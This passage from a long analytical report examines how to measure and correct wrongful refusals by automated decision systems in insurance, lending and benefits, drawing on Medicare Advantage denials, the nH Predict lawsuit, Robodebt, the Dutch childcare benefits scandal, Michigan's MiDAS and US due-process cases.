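The paperwork is not always missing, though. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) describes an insurer that refused a patient a bladder treatment, saying it had no records that the patient had used the drug before, even though the request had included them.

An insurer may also overturn its own refusal to avoid outside review. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a refusal on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. KFF explains that a reversal there counts against the plan's star rating, its public quality score. Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and the marketplace plans that individuals buy have no such automatic review. Their insurers overturned only 47% and 43% of appealed refusals, respectively, in 2025. HHS OIG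 has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers look more carefully at appeals. If so, their higher overturn rate might partly reflect more careful review. These markets also serve different patients, so the comparison does not show why the rates differ.

If only half of the overturned nursing-facility refusals were mistakes, the lowest possible error rate would fall from 17% to about 9%. Upheld refusals can also be wrong, which matters most where appeals usually fail. For long-term care hospitals, counting every upheld refusal as wrong would raise the highest possible error rate from 77% to 100%.

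HHS OIG's investigators themselves said, according to Healthcare Dive, that their data could not show whether the refusals were inappropriate.

### The "90% error rate"

Patients and families are suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company knows the model "has a 90% error rate", a figure that news coverage has often repeated.

The complaint bases its error rate for nH Predict on an overturn rate. It alleges, "upon information and belief", that more than 90% of refusals are reversed on internal appeal or before a federal administrative law judge. That figure must cover only the refusals that people appealed, because the complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Finding nH Predict's error rate would require comparing its predictions with the care that patients turned out to need, which the complaint does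 not do.

The 0.2% figure comes from a KFF analysis of marketplace plans in 2021, and people in Medicare Advantage appeal far more often. Even if both figures were right for UnitedHealth's patients, the error rate could be anywhere between 0.2% and almost 100%.

The plaintiffs also allege in the complaint that UnitedHealth usually defaults or agrees to pay when a case reaches a judge, so that nobody gets far enough to challenge its practices in court. If this is true, its defeats at that stage are a legal tactic and little evidence of whether the refusals were wrong, which further weakens the 90% figure. Several plaintiffs also lost their appeals, among them the family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man with a broken leg and ankle. An overturn rate counts those refusals as correct, although the plaintiffs argue they were wrong.

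HHS OIG's 97% for naviHealth is also an overturn rate, so it does not confirm the 90%. It concerns requests for admission, whereas several of the plaintiffs complain that the insurer stopped paying partway through a stay. According to The Hospitalist, naviHealth has said that the lawsuit has no merit and that nobody used the model to make coverage decisions. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that the parties were still disputing the pleadings in August 2026.

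If the plaintiffs' figure is accurate, most of the UnitedHealth refusals that people challenged were overturned or withdrawn. That would be a strong reason to check a sample of the unchallenged refusals, but it is not enough to calculate the model's error rate.

### Loans that nobody made

A doctor can read the file of a patient whose insurer refused to cover nursing care and judge whether the patient needed it. A lender cannot check a rejected loan application this way because it never made the loan and so has no repayments to examine, a problem known as selective labels.

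*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) recounts how Lakkaraju and colleagues described the problem in 2017 using the example of bail. A court can see whether a defendant commits a crime while awaiting trial only if a judge releases them.

Lenders have long tried to estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid, using methods called reject inference. The simplest fits a model to approved borrowers and applies it to the rejected applicants. Another gives extra weight to approved borrowers who resemble the rejected applicants. Some lenders assume that rejected applicants would default more often than their scores suggest, and multiply the estimated default rate by two or three. Others check whether the applicants repaid loans they got elsewhere, which provides actual repayment data, but only for people whom another lender accepted.

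A lender's records can look the same whether its refusals were right or wrong. Suppose 10% of approved borrowers with a certain score default, and loan officers turned down another 1,000 applicants with that score after talking to them. The officers may have noticed real warning signs, and 30% of those applicants would have defaulted, or they may have disliked the applicants' accents, and only 10% would have.

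*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions for a single answer. First, among people with the same recorded details, approval must not depend on anything else that predicts repayment. This condition fails when a loan officer relies on private impressions. Second, every type of applicant must have some chance of approval, which is not the case under a fixed score cutoff. When decision-makers act on unrecorded information, the paper can offer only a range, much like the ranges from appeals. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, add that the standard corrections for biased samples often fail even when the decision-makers had no private information.

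Retraining a model on its own approvals makes matters worse, because it corrects wrong approvals but preserves wrong refusals. If the model is too generous to a group, the lender sees the defaults and adjusts it, but if the model is too harsh, the lender stops lending to the group and collects no repayment data that could reveal the error.

Suppose a lender serves 100 small groups of borrowers, each with a true default rate of 6%. It lends to 100 people in each group every year and drops any group whose defaults exceed 8% that year. By chance alone, about 15 groups will exceed 8% in the first year. If the lender never goes back to a group it has dropped, it will have wrongly excluded about 55 of them after five years. The groups it still serves continue to default at about 6%, as the model predicts, so its performance reports look fine. Real lenders pool several years of data and don't drop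 whole groups so crudely, which slows the process but does not reverse it.

### Deciding a random sample again

The most direct way to find wrong refusals is to take a random sample of refusals and have someone else decide each case from scratch. A random sample includes people who never appealed. Ideally, approvals are mixed in with the refusals and the new reviewers cannot see the original decisions, so they are not tempted to agree with them.

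For its 2022 review, HHS OIG drew a random sample of refusals that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019. The sample included 247 refused requests for prior authorization. Specialists in Medicare's rules checked each file. Where the answer depended on medical need, a doctor read the records, and a panel of three doctors had to agree before a treatment counted as necessary.

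HHS OIG estimated that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules, or about 1,600 that week. Insurers had reversed some of these wrong refusals within three months, mostly after appeals, but the reversals amounted to only 3% of all refusals, so roughly three-quarters of the wrong refusals still stood. The insurers had reversed every wrong refusal in the sample that someone appealed.

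These results also show where the actual error rate fell within the range that appeal data allow. In 2018 Medicare Advantage insurers refused 1.5 million requests and overturned 86,193 refusals on appeal, which puts the minimum error rate at just under 6%. The 13% rate from the following year is about twice that minimum and far below the top of the range. It implies that about one in ten unappealed refusals was wrong. An estimate that assumed they were wrong half as often as appealed ones would have put the overall error rate above 40%.

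If one in ten unappealed nursing-facility refusals was also wrong in June 2024, the error rate for nursing-facility refusals was about 25%, not 56%. The one-in-ten figure comes from a different mix of services five years earlier, so this estimate could be well off. It is still better than a guess based on no measurement, and a new review of nursing-facility refusals could replace it.

The 13% estimate is also uncertain. It comes from 247 cases, so it could be several points too high or too low. The rule specialists saw the insurer's reasons for refusing, which could have influenced their judgments. Medicare's guidance was too vague to show whether insurers could add their own medical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a scan, so some of the refusals in the 13% may have been allowed.

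Re-decision can also reveal faults that nobody was looking for. The same review sampled refusals to pay for treatment that patients had already received, and found that 18% were wrong. In one case, involving a $108 claim, an insurer's system had picked the wrong tax number for a physical therapist, so the therapist appeared to be outside its network. The insurer discovered this silent failure only when the inspectors asked for the file. It then found that the same fault might have affected 163 other payment requests.

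A review of refusals mainly requires expert time. HHS OIG does not report what its review cost, but doctors had to read the records in 162 of the 430 prior authorization and payment cases. The ethical objection is that reviewers learn of patients who went without care and may do nothing for them except count them. HHS OIG collected its files three months after the refusals, when some of the patients may no longer have been able to benefit. An operator that runs such a review should decide beforehand who will contact the people it finds were wrongly refused and what it will offer them.

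In American unemployment insurance, independent state investigators audit random samples of both paid and refused claims every week under Department of Labor rules. NELP's *Workers Denied* (2025), a brief from an American workers' rights group, notes that states must take part and that the audits aim to find problems that affect the whole system.

A lender can re-decide a file to check whether it applied its own criteria correctly, but it cannot learn from the file whether the applicant would have repaid.

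### Lending to some rejected applicants

To learn how many refusals are wrong, the lender has to make some of the loans it would otherwise refuse. If it lends to rejected applicants picked at random, their repayments show how many of the others would probably have repaid. Random choice also meets both conditions for a single answer, since every type of applicant in the lottery has a chance of approval and nobody's private impressions affect the draw.

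Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman ran such an experiment with a South African lender and published it in 2010 as *Expanding Credit Access*. The lender's staff reconsidered a random selection of almost 800 applicants who had been narrowly rejected. The loans had an annual interest rate of about 200%, but they still left borrowers better off on a wide range of measures. There was also some evidence that the lender profited from them, which suggests that it had set its bar too high. The experiment could not show how applicants far below the bar would have done.

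The cost depends on how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans to randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise refuse, losing $3,000 on each default and earning $500 on each loan that is repaid. If 20% default, it loses $600,000 and earns $400,000, so the information costs it $200,000. If only 10% default, it makes $150,000 and learns that its refusals were losing it money.

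A lender that approves some applicants it expects to default, partly to collect data, exposes them to debt collection and damaged credit records. Small loans to people just below the cutoff reduce this harm but don't remove it. A benefits agency may have no legal power to pay people who do not appear to qualify. It also has less need to, since investigators can usually establish entitlement from the facts.

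### Comparing strict and lenient reviewers

Sometimes past decisions can serve as an experiment. If an operator assigns files to reviewers at random and some reviewers approve more than others, the outcomes of the extra approvals show what happens to people whom a stricter reviewer would have refused.

Suppose two loan officers each receive 1,000 similar applicants. The strict one approves 700, of whom 35 default. The lenient one approves 800, of whom 47 default. The extra 100 loans brought 12 more defaults, a rate of 12%. If the lender breaks even at a default rate of 15%, the strict officer was wrong on business grounds to turn those 100 people down. The calculation assumes that the lenient officer would also have approved everyone the strict one did. It provides no information about the 200 applicants whom both would refuse.

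Will Dobbie and colleagues used this design in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (2021) to study a high-cost British lender that assigned applicants to loan examiners more or less at random. Among borderline applicants, immigrants and older people brought in more long-run profit than others did, which means that examiners had been holding them to a higher standard. The short-run measure that the lender used to assess its examiners showed no bias.

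The comparison is much weaker without random assignment. The Senate subcommittee's letter reports that UnitedHealthcare refused 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, while 16 smaller insurers refused 41% on average. If their patients were alike, the smaller insurers would have approved 25 of every 66 requests that UnitedHealthcare refused, or 38%. But the patients may have differed, and the smaller insurers may have approved too many requests. Overturn rates do not show how many refusals were wrong either, since for rehabilitation they ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another.

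This design takes little extra work because it uses decisions that reviewers have already made, though it needs a lot of them. However, it relies on differences between reviewers, and whether someone gets a loan should not depend on who reviews the application. An operator that notices such differences has a duty to eliminate them, even though doing so removes the evidence the design needs.

When one model with one threshold decides every case, the operator cannot compare lenient reviewers with strict ones. To estimate how many refusals are wrong, it has to go back to re-deciding refused cases or lending to some of the people the model would reject.

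## What makes a decision reversible, and for whom

Finding a wrong refusal helps the affected person only if someone can still put it right. A decision is reversible if someone can undo its effects. It is compensable if nobody can undo them but something else, usually money, can make up for them. It is irreversible if neither is possible. The same decision can fall into different classes depending on when the correction comes and whose losses count.

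### Compensating transactions

The idea of compensation comes from database engineering. A database usually treats a job as a transaction that either finishes completely or leaves no trace, and it typically locks the records involved until the job ends. That works for a bank transfer that takes a fraction of a second, but a long job, such as processing claims at an insurance company, would hold up other jobs that need those records.

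In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long job into a series of short transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, each of which takes effect immediately. The programmer also writes a compensating transaction, Cᵢ, for each step Tᵢ that might need undoing. If the job fails after step *j*, the system runs the compensating transactions in reverse order, from Cⱼ back to C₁.

A compensating transaction undoes a failed job's own change while keeping changes others have made since. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations, a customer's job adds one, and four other people then book seats. If the customer's job fails, resetting the count to 40 would erase the other four bookings, so the compensating transaction subtracts one, leaving 44.

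Some steps are harder to take back. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest sending a second letter to explain the problem with a mistaken one, and asking the bank to stop a mistaken cheque, but they concede that there may be no way to compensate for firing a missile. If the program that compensates for a step contains a bug, the system can go neither forward nor back until a person fixes the bug.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) applies the same classes to AI agents. An action is reversible if another action exactly cancels it, and compensable if a follow-up action leaves things in an acceptable state. It is irreversible if no compensation exists or the cost is prohibitive. The operator usually judges what counts as "acceptable" or "prohibitive".

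*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the party that acted can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. An issued refusal always fails the last condition because the applicant has received it, so on a literal reading no refusal is fully reversible, even one that the insurer withdraws within the hour. For decisions about people, it is more useful to ask whether the person has lost anything that the correction does not give back.

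### Record, payment and person

"Reversal" can mean changing the record, paying what the operator owed, or restoring the person to where a correct decision would have left them.

Suppose an agency wrongly stops a tenant's housing support of $900 a month and discovers the mistake four months later. It changes her status back to "eligible" in a minute and pays her the missing $3,600. But by then she has borrowed money at a cost of $400 in interest, lost her flat and spent $2,000 on moving. The agency would have to pay $6,000 in total to cover her financial losses, and even that would not get her flat back if someone else now lives there.

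Published figures on reversals mostly count changes to the recorded decision. An overturn rate counts a refusal as reversed once the insurer changes its decision, even if the patient never received the care.

Even changing the record can go wrong if the operator restores an old copy of the file. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on text files that someone else had edited after an AI agent made a mistake. Restoring the saved copy erased the later edits every time. Merging the versions kept later edits in a different paragraph, but a person had to resolve overlapping changes. Similarly, a benefits agency that restored a claimant's file to the day before a wrong refusal could delete her later report of a child's birth.

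### How long the correction takes

If an insurer refuses a patient's rehabilitation on Monday and approves it on Tuesday, she loses a day. If she pays for the care herself and the insurer approves it a month later, it can reimburse her with interest. But if she goes home without the care and never walks unaided again, a later approval does very little for her. Similarly, a bank that wrongly refuses to modify a mortgage can easily correct its mistake only until it forecloses. Wells Fargo wrongly refused modifications to hundreds of customers and then foreclosed on their homes.

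A decision stays reversible only if the correction arrives before the person's first permanent loss. The time needed includes detecting the error, finding the people affected and paying them. HMRC took about ten weeks to recognise its error with Child Benefit. A household with six weeks of savings would have run out of money a month before that. Waiting for a correction harms some people much more than others, which is one reason for holding a hearing before stopping a benefit.

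Silent failures can last for years, so small monthly risks add up. Suppose each wrongly refused person has a 2% chance of suffering a permanent loss each month. After six months, 11% of them will have suffered one (1 − 0.98⁶), and after four years 62% will have. In practice, the risk is probably higher in the first few months, when the people with the least savings run out of money.

The Dutch government has a standard scheme to compensate parents for wrongly reclaimed childcare benefits. According to a March 2026 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the scheme does not presume further damage if the authorities quickly corrected the demand, or if the parent repaid less than €2,000 a year over one or two years. Parents can still submit evidence of damage, which matters because losing €1,500 can make a poor family miss its rent.

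### Copies and missing people

An operator can correct its own files, but other organisations may already hold copies of the decision. *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that an agent's outside effects often cannot be literally undone because the agent does not own them. A lender that reports a default by mistake has the same problem. A credit agency may have stored the report, a debt collector may have bought the debt, and another bank may have used the report to refuse a mortgage.

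If five organisations hold a copy of an incorrect record and each correction has a 90% chance of getting through, all five copies are corrected only 59% of the time. Correcting a credit file also does not reopen a mortgage application that was decided using the old file. When Equifax repaired its scoring code, new scores were correct, but lenders had already made decisions using the old ones.

Scale also makes it harder to find the people harmed. The operator knows whom to contact after one wrong refusal, but after 100,000 over several years it has to search old records for people who may have moved, changed their names or died. If it identifies 90% of them, reaches 70% of those and receives claims from half of the people it reaches, only about 32% of those harmed will be paid. Paying everyone it reaches without requiring a claim would raise that to 63%.

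### The insurer's loss and the patient's

For an insurer, wrongly refusing a claim is a safer mistake than wrongly paying one. If it wrongly refuses a $10,000 claim, it can pay the $10,000 later, and it has the use of the money in the meantime. If it wrongly pays the claim, it may never get the money back. Even if it recovers half of such payments, each one costs it $5,000 on average.

| Mistake | For the insurer | For the patient |
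|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusal of treatment | Reversible: it can pay later | Possibly irreversible: the chance to benefit may pass |
| Wrong payment | Often irreversible: the money may be gone | No loss, unless the insurer later demands it back |

When the operator is a government, it can often recover a payment by deducting money from later benefits or taking a tax refund. But this can harm a household that spent the money in good faith, as happened in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan.

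### Registers of reversible actions

In some proposals for controlling AI agents, the operator keeps a register of what an agent can do and how hard each action is to undo. Actions that are harder to undo get stricter checks.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sets out twelve classes of action for such a register. It labels moving funds "irreversible", closing a case "semi-reversible" and recommending an outcome "fully reversible". These labels make sense as a measure of what a bank can take back, but they are misleading if a claims agent recommends refusing urgent treatment and a busy employee approves the recommendation without reading the file.

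Suppose an insurer makes 800 payments and 200 refusals a day, and its staff have time to check 100 decisions. If its register labels only payments "irreversible", staff will check 100 payments and no refusals. This follows the register exactly but makes patients no safer. The register may not even list a refusal as a decision if the agent only closes a file and sends a standard letter.

Waghmare and Sufi also define their classes from the perspective of the party that acts. They count an action as compensable only if that party accepts whatever difference remains afterwards, but a patient might not accept that difference.

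Their own labels show how much a rating depends on such assumptions. They drafted labels for 536 software tools, and Sufi then reviewed a sample. Of the 148 labels Sufi gave, 75 matched the draft, 67 rated the action as harder to undo and six rated it as easier. Some of the disagreement was about whether outsiders would see the effect and who could repair it. Sufi mostly approved ratings that an AI had suggested, so these numbers do not measure how accurate the register is. They do suggest that a label can look certain even when the rating is disputed.

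A register for credit, claims or benefits therefore needs two reversibility labels for each action, one for the operator and one for the affected person. The affected person's label should include a time limit, such as "reversible if corrected within three days", and someone other than the operator should review it. Records of what happened to people after past corrections would be better evidence for that label than the operator's opinion. The stricter of the two labels should determine which checks the action requires.

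This would cost money, and checking every refusal could delay decisions for people with valid claims. Staff can use the time limit to identify the refusals that will soon do permanent harm and check those first. *Task-State Governance* (2026) adds a useful rule that software should not offer an "undo" button for effects that nobody can undo. Operators could apply the same rule to their reports by not counting harm as undone just because a case was reopened.

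### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment approving the latest settlement, describes how it worked. The government took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a set period and compared the result with the fortnightly income the person had reported while on benefits. If the person could not explain a difference, the government raised a debt. The scheme applied a fixed rule and used no machine learning.

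Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income in the second half. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, so she appears to have lied each time she reported zero.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of just under A$2,000 each. It took the money from benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) adds that some people paid after demands from debt collectors. For some people, a proper recalculation produced a debt at least as large as the amount collected, though the original demand was still unlawful.

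The failure was silent for only part of those four years. Beach notes that a tribunal had repeatedly rejected averaging and that the government had legal advice that the practice was unlawful.

Changing the records was fairly quick. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government decided in 2020 to reduce to zero every debt based on income averaging. Most refunds followed in late 2020, according to Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*. A first settlement paid people about A$112 million in September 2022, roughly the interest they could have earned on the money.

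Compensation for other losses has taken much longer. The court approved another A$475 million in June 2026. Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, reports that about 125,000 claimants had registered, equal to 29% of the people the government had pursued. The government had written to eligible people by post, email or text, but those who did not register in time get nothing from the new settlement.

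Claimants can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment. The fixed payment is A$1,750 for people who had money taken and A$1,000 for those who paid nothing but can show that the demand caused them a loss. An individual assessment can bring much more, but the settlement caps compensation for psychiatric illness at A$50,000. Beach expected the last of these payments by the end of July 2028. Services Australia, in *New robodebt class action settlement* (updated in October 2026), expects the first ones in mid-2028, about 13 years after robodebt began.

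Even paying compensation could have caused new losses. Without changes to the law, the payments could have been taxable or counted as income for people on benefits, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. The government promised exemptions and proposed to legislate the income tax exemption by the end of June 2027.

Other harm cannot be undone. The BBC's *Robodebt* describes people who took out loans, sold their cars or spent their savings to pay debts they did not owe. The royal commission also found that the scheme had caused suicides. Osborne's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* reports that these deaths may have prompted reviews of individual cases but did not lead the departments to review the scheme properly. The settlement covers funeral costs and compensates some bereaved relatives who became ill, but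 Beach wrote that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate" for the suffering.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From the mid-2000s until 2019, its tax authority wrongly treated many of them as fraudsters or reclaimed whole years of allowance over small mistakes. From 2013, a self-learning risk model helped choose which applications officials examined. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor.

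Much of the harm came from how officials then handled the individual cases. The criteria for recognising victims of bias include having an allowance stopped without an individual assessment and having it cut over the slightest irregularity.

More than 69,000 people registered for compensation, and the authorities had assessed them all by the end of 2025, according to a government letter published by the Dutch parliament. Each recognised victim received at least €30,000, and the average was €40,400. A flat minimum is quick to pay because nobody has to calculate each parent's loss, but it overpays some people and falls far short for others.

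The number of people wronged is still disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2026), the junior minister in charge of the programme, rejects this. Surviving records can show that the authority sent a parent a standard letter, but not whether or how the parent replied. Settling the question would require repeating every assessment, which the junior minister refuses to do because it would upset parents and cause delay. Recognised parents keep their money, so the government has in effect chosen to make any wrong grants irreversible to protect people it has already harmed.

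Compensation for further damage, such as lost income or a lost home, is far from complete. By June 2026 parents had submitted more than 20,000 claims, which would have taken another ten to twenty years to clear under the old procedure. Most parents now choose SGH, a foundation that works out the damage from each parent's story. It closes about 300 claims a month and needs to close at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). It had about 7,250 claims open in July, which would take two years to clear at 300 a month.

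The government wanted to finish redress for the benefits scandal by the end of 2027, but Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that it is likely to miss this target and that a year's delay would cost about €200 million. The budget is approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. That is about €174,000 for each person who registered, more than four times the average payment after the first assessment, but the budget also covers support, debts and further damage.

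Some of the remaining problems are outside the government's control. About 1,700 of the affected parents who receive support live abroad, in 45 countries. Dutch law gave parents a one-year pause on debt collection, but the state secretary cannot force foreign creditors to observe it. A parent's compensation may also count against her benefits in the country where she now lives. The Dutch government will pay for her to move back, but she has to find a home there herself.

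### Michigan's MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, began handling the state's unemployment insurance claims in October 2013. It used fixed rules to compare claimants' reports with employers' records. In some cases it spread a quarter's earnings evenly across its weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual income.

MiDAS sent a questionnaire to each claimant it flagged, often through an online account that the person no longer checked. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the system could issue a fraud finding without any official reviewing the case. Michigan then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount and 12% interest. Someone who had received $5,000 could owe $25,000 before interest. The state collected the money from wages and tax refunds.

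The state stopped making these findings automatically in 2015, after almost two years. It later reviewed about 22,000 findings that the software had made alone and reversed 93% of them. Unlike an overturn rate, this figure does not depend on who appealed. Estimates of the total number of people wrongly accused are around 40,000.

By 2017 Michigan had refunded about $21 million. The state's Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year. Split equally among 40,000 people, that would be $500 each, though not all of them qualified. Some had already filed for bankruptcy, which a refund does not remove from their history.

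### The three cases compared

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it decided | Averaged income and compared it with fortnightly reports | A risk model selected some cases, and officials decided them | Matched records and treated silence as fraud |
| Machine learning | No | Yes, to select cases | No |
| People wrongly pursued | About 433,000 | Disputed; more than 69,000 registered | About 40,000 |
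| Time until it stopped | Just over four years | More than ten years | Almost two years |
| Repaid by 2026 | Refunds and A$112 million; payment of a further A$475 million only beginning | At least €30,000 to each recognised victim; many claims for further damage still open | About $21 million in refunds, plus a $20 million settlement |
| Not restored | Lives, health, and cars and savings people gave up | Lost homes and businesses, and years of debt | Credit histories after bankruptcy |

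Only the Dutch authorities used machine learning, and only to choose which cases officials examined. The rules behind Robodebt and MiDAS were simple enough for a programmer to read, so banning machine learning would not have prevented either scheme.

Fixed rules probably made it easier to correct the records. Australia could identify every debt based on averaging, and in 2020 it decided to cancel them all. Dutch officials had used their own judgment, so the authorities had to consider each parent's account, and they did not finish the first assessments until the end of 2025. But the fixed rule helped Australia much less with compensating people. Australia still has to assess each person's losses individually, and the compensation payments have not begun.

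## When a check must come before a decision takes effect

Australia and Michigan demanded money from people before anyone had established what those people had earned in the weeks at issue. Correcting the demands took years, and some of the harm was beyond correction. Cases like these are the usual grounds for a prior check, meaning any check that the operator completes before a decision takes effect. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

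1. An operator can correct a wrong decision later only if someone notices that it is wrong.
2. Many of the people harmed never appeal, so the operator does not hear from them.
3. Their losses grow in the meantime, and some of those losses are permanent.
4. Some checks must therefore come before the decision takes effect.

The conclusion also depends on the prior check catching errors that later correction would miss or reach too late, and on it preventing more harm than it causes through expense and delay.

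### Testing the premises

Someone has to notice an error, but this doesn't have to be the person it harmed. An operator that re-decides a random sample of cases can find faults nobody complained about.

Prior checks can also miss errors. If software misreads a wage, a second official who looks at the same file will see the same wrong income. A prior check helps catch silent failures only if it uses information that the first decision lacked.

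HMRC's payroll check on Child Benefit claims used employers' records, which are independent of airline data. After dropping the check from the start of the process, HMRC ran a simplified version in October and November 2025 on families whose payments it had already suspended. According to the National Audit Office, this restored 5,327 payments, about 38% of the wrongful suspensions. In the pilot, HMRC had run the check before suspending payments, which spared 527 of the 1,938 eligible families that the travel data flagged, or 27%. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the later version was more lenient and the travel data covered a longer period. But both times the check missed most of the eligible families, partly because payroll records do not cover the self-employed. To protect the rest, HMRC would have had to ask them before stopping their payments.

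The second premise is well supported, since patients appealed fewer than one in five refusals of nursing-facility care. But it also means that many prior checks are weaker, because a letter that invites objections helps only those who open it and reply. HMRC now gives parents a month to reply before it suspends payments and another month before it makes a final decision. This is far better than the ten days MiDAS allowed, but a parent who never answers still loses the benefit. Only checks that the operator can make without a reply, such as looking up payroll records, protect people who do not respond.

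Low compensation figures have the same weakness as low appeal rates. By April 2026 HMRC had paid a total of £3,200 to 51 people, or about one in 280 of the families whose benefit it had wrongly suspended. When auditors asked about claimants' experience, HMRC pointed to the low total. But it offered compensation only to people who could show financial loss or distress, so the total is weak evidence about families who did not ask.

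The third premise is true of only some decisions, since a refund with interest can make up for an overcharge but not for a lost home. HMRC had resolved 93% of the eligible families' cases by the end of December 2025, which left about 1,000 families still waiting. An operator rarely knows which families have enough savings to get through a wait like that.

### Welfare payments in New York

American courts have considered the same argument as a question of constitutional law. In the late 1960s New York City gave welfare recipients seven days' notice before it stopped their payments. A recipient could object in writing to a senior official but could not appear in person. A full hearing was available only after the money had stopped. The rules required the hearing within ten working days and a decision within twelve more, but officials missed these deadlines.

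In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that this procedure violated the constitutional guarantee of due process. Stopping welfare during a dispute could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". That person must also spend time finding food and rent, which makes it harder to fight the agency. On the Court's reasoning, the loss is therefore one reason people do not appeal, which links the second premise to the third.

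The hearing could be informal. The city had to give the recipient notice of its reasons and let her speak to the person making the decision and question any witnesses against her. She could bring a lawyer, though the city did not have to provide one. The decision-maker had to be impartial and explain the result.

Notice with reasons is especially valuable when software makes the decision. A claimant who sees the income figure behind the decision can compare it with information that is missing from the file, which makes her a better check than a second official looking at the same screen.

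### Disability benefits and the three factors

Six years later the Court declined to extend the rule to Social Security disability benefits. George Eldridge had received these benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him it thought his disability had ended. He replied in writing, but the agency stood by its conclusion and his payments stopped. He could have had a hearing afterwards, but the final decision would have come more than a year after the cutoff.

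Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, wrote for the majority that courts should weigh three factors:

- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk of error under the existing procedure, and the probable value of any additional safeguard
- the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard

On each of these, Powell thought Eldridge's case weaker than the welfare recipients'. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need. The decision depended mostly on medical reports, which doctors could explain in writing. Hearings on demand would cost money that might otherwise go to deserving claimants. Eldridge had also had a check before his benefits stopped, because the agency told him its reasons and let him respond, so the judgment is not a precedent for stopping someone's benefits without asking them anything first.

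The parties disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. They cited reversal rates ranging from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of the reconsidered decisions that claimants appealed. Powell gave these figures limited weight, partly because claimants could submit new evidence at each stage.

The weakest part of the opinion is its reliance on back pay, which would not return a foreclosed home. Powell reasoned that a claimant who eventually won would receive everything owed, so only uninterrupted income was at stake. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and had their furniture repossessed, and that the parents and children were sleeping in one bed.

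Savings would not have covered the wait for most families either. In 1965, the families of disabled workers had a median income of $2,836 a year and median liquid assets of $940, about four months of that income, according to a footnote in FindLaw's copy of the judgment.

Powell answered that the poorest claimants had other support. About a quarter of the disabled workers on this benefit also received Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a means-tested payment that did offer a hearing before termination. But SSI used the same definition of disability, so someone the agency had just found no longer disabled could not turn to it as a replacement.

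The Due Process Clause restrains governments, so neither case sets rules for private lenders and insurers. These companies can still use the three factors to choose which decisions to check before they take effect.

### Benefits that continue during an appeal

Congress later gave disabled people more protection than the Court had required. The Social Security Administration (2010) explains that people can choose to keep their benefits while they appeal a finding, made after 11 January 1983, that their disability has ended. Congress introduced this option to prevent financial hardship and made it permanent in 1990. The payments can last until an administrative law judge has heard the case (Social Security Administration, *Benefit Continuation*, 2015).

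The agency still decides first and holds the hearing later, as in Eldridge's case, but the decision has no financial effect in between. People who use the option therefore get most of the benefit of a prior hearing.

The Social Security Administration requires people to make the request within 10 days of receiving the decision, unless they have a good reason for the delay. This protection also depends on the person replying.

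Continued payment also carries a risk, because anyone who loses the appeal must repay the cash benefits received in the meantime, according to DisabilitySecrets' *Can You Get Disability Benefits While You Appeal*. At $1,000 a month, a year's appeal could end in a debt of $12,000. Some people with good cases will refuse continued payments because they cannot be sure of winning. When the Court decided Eldridge's case, the law stopped the agency from recovering money from someone who was not at fault if recovery would be unfair or defeat the purpose of the benefit. A waiver like that reduces the risk, but a claimant deciding within 10 days cannot know whether she will get one.

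### The value of waiting

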